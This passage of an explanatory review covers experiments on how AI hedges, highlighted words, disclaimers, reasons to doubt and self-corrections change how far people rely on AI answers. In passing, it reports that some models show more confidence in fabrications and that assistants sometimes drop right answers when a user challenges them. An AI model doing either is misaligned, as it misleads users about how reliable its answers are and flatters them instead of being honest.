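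Participants' comments fit this reading. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group pointed to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often mentioned conflicting sources or a hard question. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system in future, although it did not rate the system as less trustworthy. But the breakdown by right and wrong answers was exploratory, and the figures for different groups come from separate statistical models, so small differences between groups may not be meaningful.

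Hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong, but they still reduced overreliance, probably because they prompted people to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged replies and 23.0% of unhedged ones. Some who searched could then reject a wrong answer and keep a right one. A user who cannot check would have only the hedge to judge by.

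Stronger wording can have much larger effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Kim's participants read a hedge followed by a full reply with links, which may have reassured them. "Maybe" also expresses more doubt than "it seems like". An assistant could make people reject almost any answer by sounding unsure enough, but that would help only if it sounded unsure when it was wrong.

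### Marking the doubtful words

One reply can contain a dozen claims, and a single hedge does not show which is shaky. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed flags would help. They gave 192 people eight medical questions of the same kind, with answers from GPT-4o-mini that were right on four. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one of these:

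- a single uncertainty score for the whole reply
- a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 51.7% | 17.3% | 65.7% |
| One score for the reply | 55.1% | 23.4% | 61.7% |
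| Diagram of arguments | 51.9% | 18.0% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 57.3% | 11.4% | 64.8% |

Shading individual words made people agree with the AI significantly more often (73.0% of the time, up from 67.4%). They accepted both right and wrong answers more often, by about the same amount, so their accuracy did not improve. None of the three formats significantly changed how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

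The shading may have failed because it was based on each word's probability, which reflects how predictable the word was to the model, and a false word can be very predictable. "22:40" might have no shading if the model's training text contained an old timetable. The researchers also deliberately kept scores that were overconfident about wrong answers, since current methods often produce them, so better scores might have helped more.

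People who saw the diagram clicked on the AI's links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and they searched the web less often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without outside sources. But these people accepted just as many wrong answers as everyone else, and they were less confident in their final answers. Doubt therefore does not always lead people to check, and a detailed display of an assistant's reasoning can seem like a substitute for checking.

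### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) used problems that people had to reason about themselves, whereas medical questions test whether people look things up. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered each question without help, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was good about half the time.

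One group received plain advice. Another received the same advice with a fixed disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. The fourth received an argument for an answer but had to work out which answer it supported. The table covers logic questions on which the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
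|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% |
| Answer withheld | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and withholding the answer both reduced overreliance significantly. They also seem to have increased underreliance, though not by a statistically significant amount. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is right. If it is right in 80 of 100 disagreements with its user, then at the rates in the table, a user with plain advice would make about 38 wrong decisions, 11 by following bad advice and 27 by rejecting good advice. With highlighting, she would make about 46, 8 by following bad advice and 38 by rejecting good advice. An experiment in which the AI is wrong half the time can therefore make a warning look more useful than it would be with a more accurate assistant.

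Bo and colleagues divided the share of good advice that people followed by the share of bad advice they followed. The disclaimer was the only measure that significantly improved this ratio, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). This is odd because the same disclaimer appeared on every answer, so it could not show which ones were wrong. It may have prompted people to reread the logic questions, which can expose a bad argument.

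The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars, where rereading would not help much. The result for logic questions needs replicating, because it comes from two questions and is one of many comparisons. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed message over time, and these participants saw it only four times.

Withholding the answer had a clearer drawback with the jars. People followed 57% of bad advice when they had to finish the calculation themselves, down from 85% with plain advice, but they also rejected 33% of good advice, up from 9%. These figures count any movement towards the advice as following it. Some people probably decided that the calculation was not worth the effort.

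People did not seem to know when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice. Across all the groups, their confidence in their answers to the logic questions rose more after these mistakes than after correct decisions. Feeling surer after consulting an assistant is therefore not a reliable sign of having used it well.

### Reasons to doubt an answer

A flag may work better if it gives the user something to think about. In later experiments on science questions and medical diagnoses, Srinivasan and Thomason's simulated AI gave reasons its recommendation might be wrong when a person's latest trust rating was high, and reasons it might be right when the rating was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance (overreliance and underreliance combined) by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. The participants included doctors, but only about 20 in each group.

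These reasons to doubt had the opposite effect to the explanations in the camouflage studies. Students in those studies learned why an aid makes errors in general, which gave them an excuse for its mistakes. A doctor who reads why a particular diagnosis may be wrong can weigh that specific reason against the patient's symptoms. The AI also gave such reasons only to people who trusted it highly, so it was less likely to discourage people who already trusted it too little.

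Srinivasan and Thomason also tested a forced pause before people could continue. It reduced overreliance but not underreliance, perhaps because extra time helps someone find a flaw in bad advice more than it helps a sceptic recognise good advice. An ordinary assistant would struggle to tell when a user's trust called for either method. The researchers asked people about their trust after every problem, and their attempts to estimate it from behaviour alone were not accurate enough.

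People also need to know what to do about a flag. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people read long AI-written texts and mark anything that seemed doubtful. Readers had trouble deciding how much of a passage to mark, and some couldn't tell whether they were unsure about it. When the subject was unfamiliar, they felt a general unease but couldn't pick out particular points to question.

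The team then built a tool that ranks the doubtful parts of a reply, explains the concern about each and suggests how to respond. In a test with 18 people who had limited time and effort to spend on checking, the tool made verification more efficient and less demanding than plain confidence cues did. In the train example, a flag might read "This time may come from an old timetable, so check the operator's Sunday page." The study was small, and efficient checking is only a step towards rejecting wrong answers, but the tool helps users see why something is doubtful and what to do about it, which shading and percentages leave them to work out.

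### Learning what an assistant's confidence means

An assistant that is always overconfident could still be useful if people learned to discount its confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can do this. Their 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's verdict on which colour was more common and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether it was. Each participant did this 50 times in a row. The colours were equally common, so people could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

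The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence followed one of four patterns. In the overconfident version, the best strategy was to believe the AI only when its confidence exceeded 75%. People in this group accepted 62% of its wrong verdicts in the first ten rounds. In the last ten, they accepted 19% of its wrong verdicts and rejected only 8% of its right ones. People learned about as well when the AI was underconfident.

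Participants had much more trouble when the confidence was reversed, meaning the AI was right more often when it reported *low* confidence. In the last ten rounds, they still accepted 35% of wrong verdicts and rejected 27% of right ones. About 44% of this group never properly learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Some real models show a similar reversal, reporting more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers.

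The conditions were ideal for learning. Confidence separated right from wrong verdicts so well that a perfect learner could have judged 97% of them correctly, and the pattern never changed. Everyday users rarely get such clear signals or prompt feedback. In the persuasion experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants learned to discount a bad assistant only when someone told them the right answers. If a user finds out the truth about only one answer in twenty, and the developer replaces the model every few months, the user may never see enough of a pattern to learn it.

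### How many errors must a flag catch?

Flags could also make people careless about answers that have none. Recall the user who accepts 95% of an assistant's answers, including 19 of the 20 wrong ones in every 100. Suppose the assistant starts flagging doubtful answers, and she now accepts 40% of flagged answers and 99% of unflagged ones. If it flags *f* of the 20 wrong answers, then:

wrong answers accepted = 0.4*f* + 0.99(20 − *f*)

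| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Answers handled well |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 19 | 4 | 77 |
| Flags on 12 wrong answers | 12.7 | 0.8 | 86.5 |
| Flag on 1 wrong answer | 19.2 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Flags on 12 wrong and 20 right answers | 12.7 | 12.6 | 74.7 |

If the assistant flags 12 of the wrong answers, she accepts about 13 wrong answers instead of 19. If it flags only one, she accepts 19.2, slightly more than with no flags, because her extra confidence in the 19 unflagged wrong answers outweighs the effect of the one warning. The assistant has to flag at least two wrong answers before she accepts fewer than she did without flags.

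If the assistant also mistakenly flags 20 right answers, she accepts 6.3 fewer wrong answers than she did without flags but rejects 8.6 more right ones. These flags are therefore worth having only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

Kim's hedging experiment casts doubt on two of these assumptions. People in the impersonal group accepted 67.2% of wrong answers that came without a hedge, almost the same share as people who never saw hedges, so there was no sign that a missing hedge made them less careful. People in the first-person group were more careful with such answers. But half the replies had hedges, and the experiment lasted only about 20 minutes. Someone who had used rare and accurate flags for months might well come to treat a missing flag as a sign that nothing was wrong, much as the students in the cockpit experiment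 treated their aid's silence.

The illustration also makes the doubtful assumption that the user accepts 40% of flagged answers whether they are right or wrong. Kim's participants accepted about half of the hedged wrong answers but more than 80% of the hedged right ones. When users can check an answer, they may lose a few minutes to a false alarm rather than reject a right answer. The illustration is more accurate for questions they cannot check.

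### When an assistant withdraws its own answer

An admission can affect whether the user stops believing the withdrawn answer and whether she accepts the assistant's later ones. Sen and Lee's experiment provides some evidence on the first effect. Belief in the chatbot Drew's false health claim fell by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale, whether Drew or an outside source corrected it. An assistant that withdraws a wrong answer may therefore reduce belief in it about as much as an outside source would, and a user is more likely to see a correction in the same conversation.

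When Drew corrected itself, people who said they had disclosed more to it also tended to change their beliefs more (r = 0.38). Sen and Lee found no such relationship when the correction came from elsewhere. They present rapport as a way to make corrections more effective, but it might make mistaken corrections just as effective. Assistants sometimes make such mistakes by abandoning right answers when a user challenges them.

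The experiment ended before Drew gave any further advice, so it can't show whether people would have followed it. Participants' comments suggest that some would have. One wrote that seeing Drew correct misinformation "makes me more confident in Drew and therefore I trust his statements more". The correction showed that Drew could fix an error, but it didn't make Drew's next health claim more likely to be true. If many users react like this, admissions could lead them to accept more of the errors an assistant doesn't catch.

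An AI that catches someone else's error does not seem to gain trust in the same way. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human adviser in a simulated chat. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course. The adviser then found the mistake by checking a rule book or asked an AI to check the schedule, or an AI stepped in automatically. Every final schedule was valid.

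People trusted the adviser less after an error and were less willing to use the adviser again. But they trusted the AI no more when it had caught an error than when there had been no error to catch. Perhaps they expected the AI to work, since it was never wrong. The researchers asked people about reuse but did not observe it, and the error was the adviser's rather than the AI's, so we can learn little from the study about what happens when an assistant withdraws its own answer.

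There is very little direct evidence on how admissions affect later reliance. The apology experiments with estimates of weight and attractiveness come closer in one respect, because they measured how far people moved towards an adviser's later estimates. A simple apology from an AI did not significantly restore that movement. But moving towards advice helps only when the advice is good, and none of these studies shows whether an assistant's admission makes people better at rejecting its next wrong answer while still accepting its right ones.

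Timing could decide whether admissions help on balance. Suppose the assistant gives 20 wrong answers in every hundred, and the user normally acts on 19 of them. If it withdraws five before she acts, and she drops all five, she acts on only about 14.9 wrong answers, even if the admissions raise her trust so much that she accepts 99% of everything else. If the same five admissions come after she has acted, they prevent none of those errors. If they still raise her acceptance to 99%, she will act on 19.8 of the 20 wrong answers in the next hundred.
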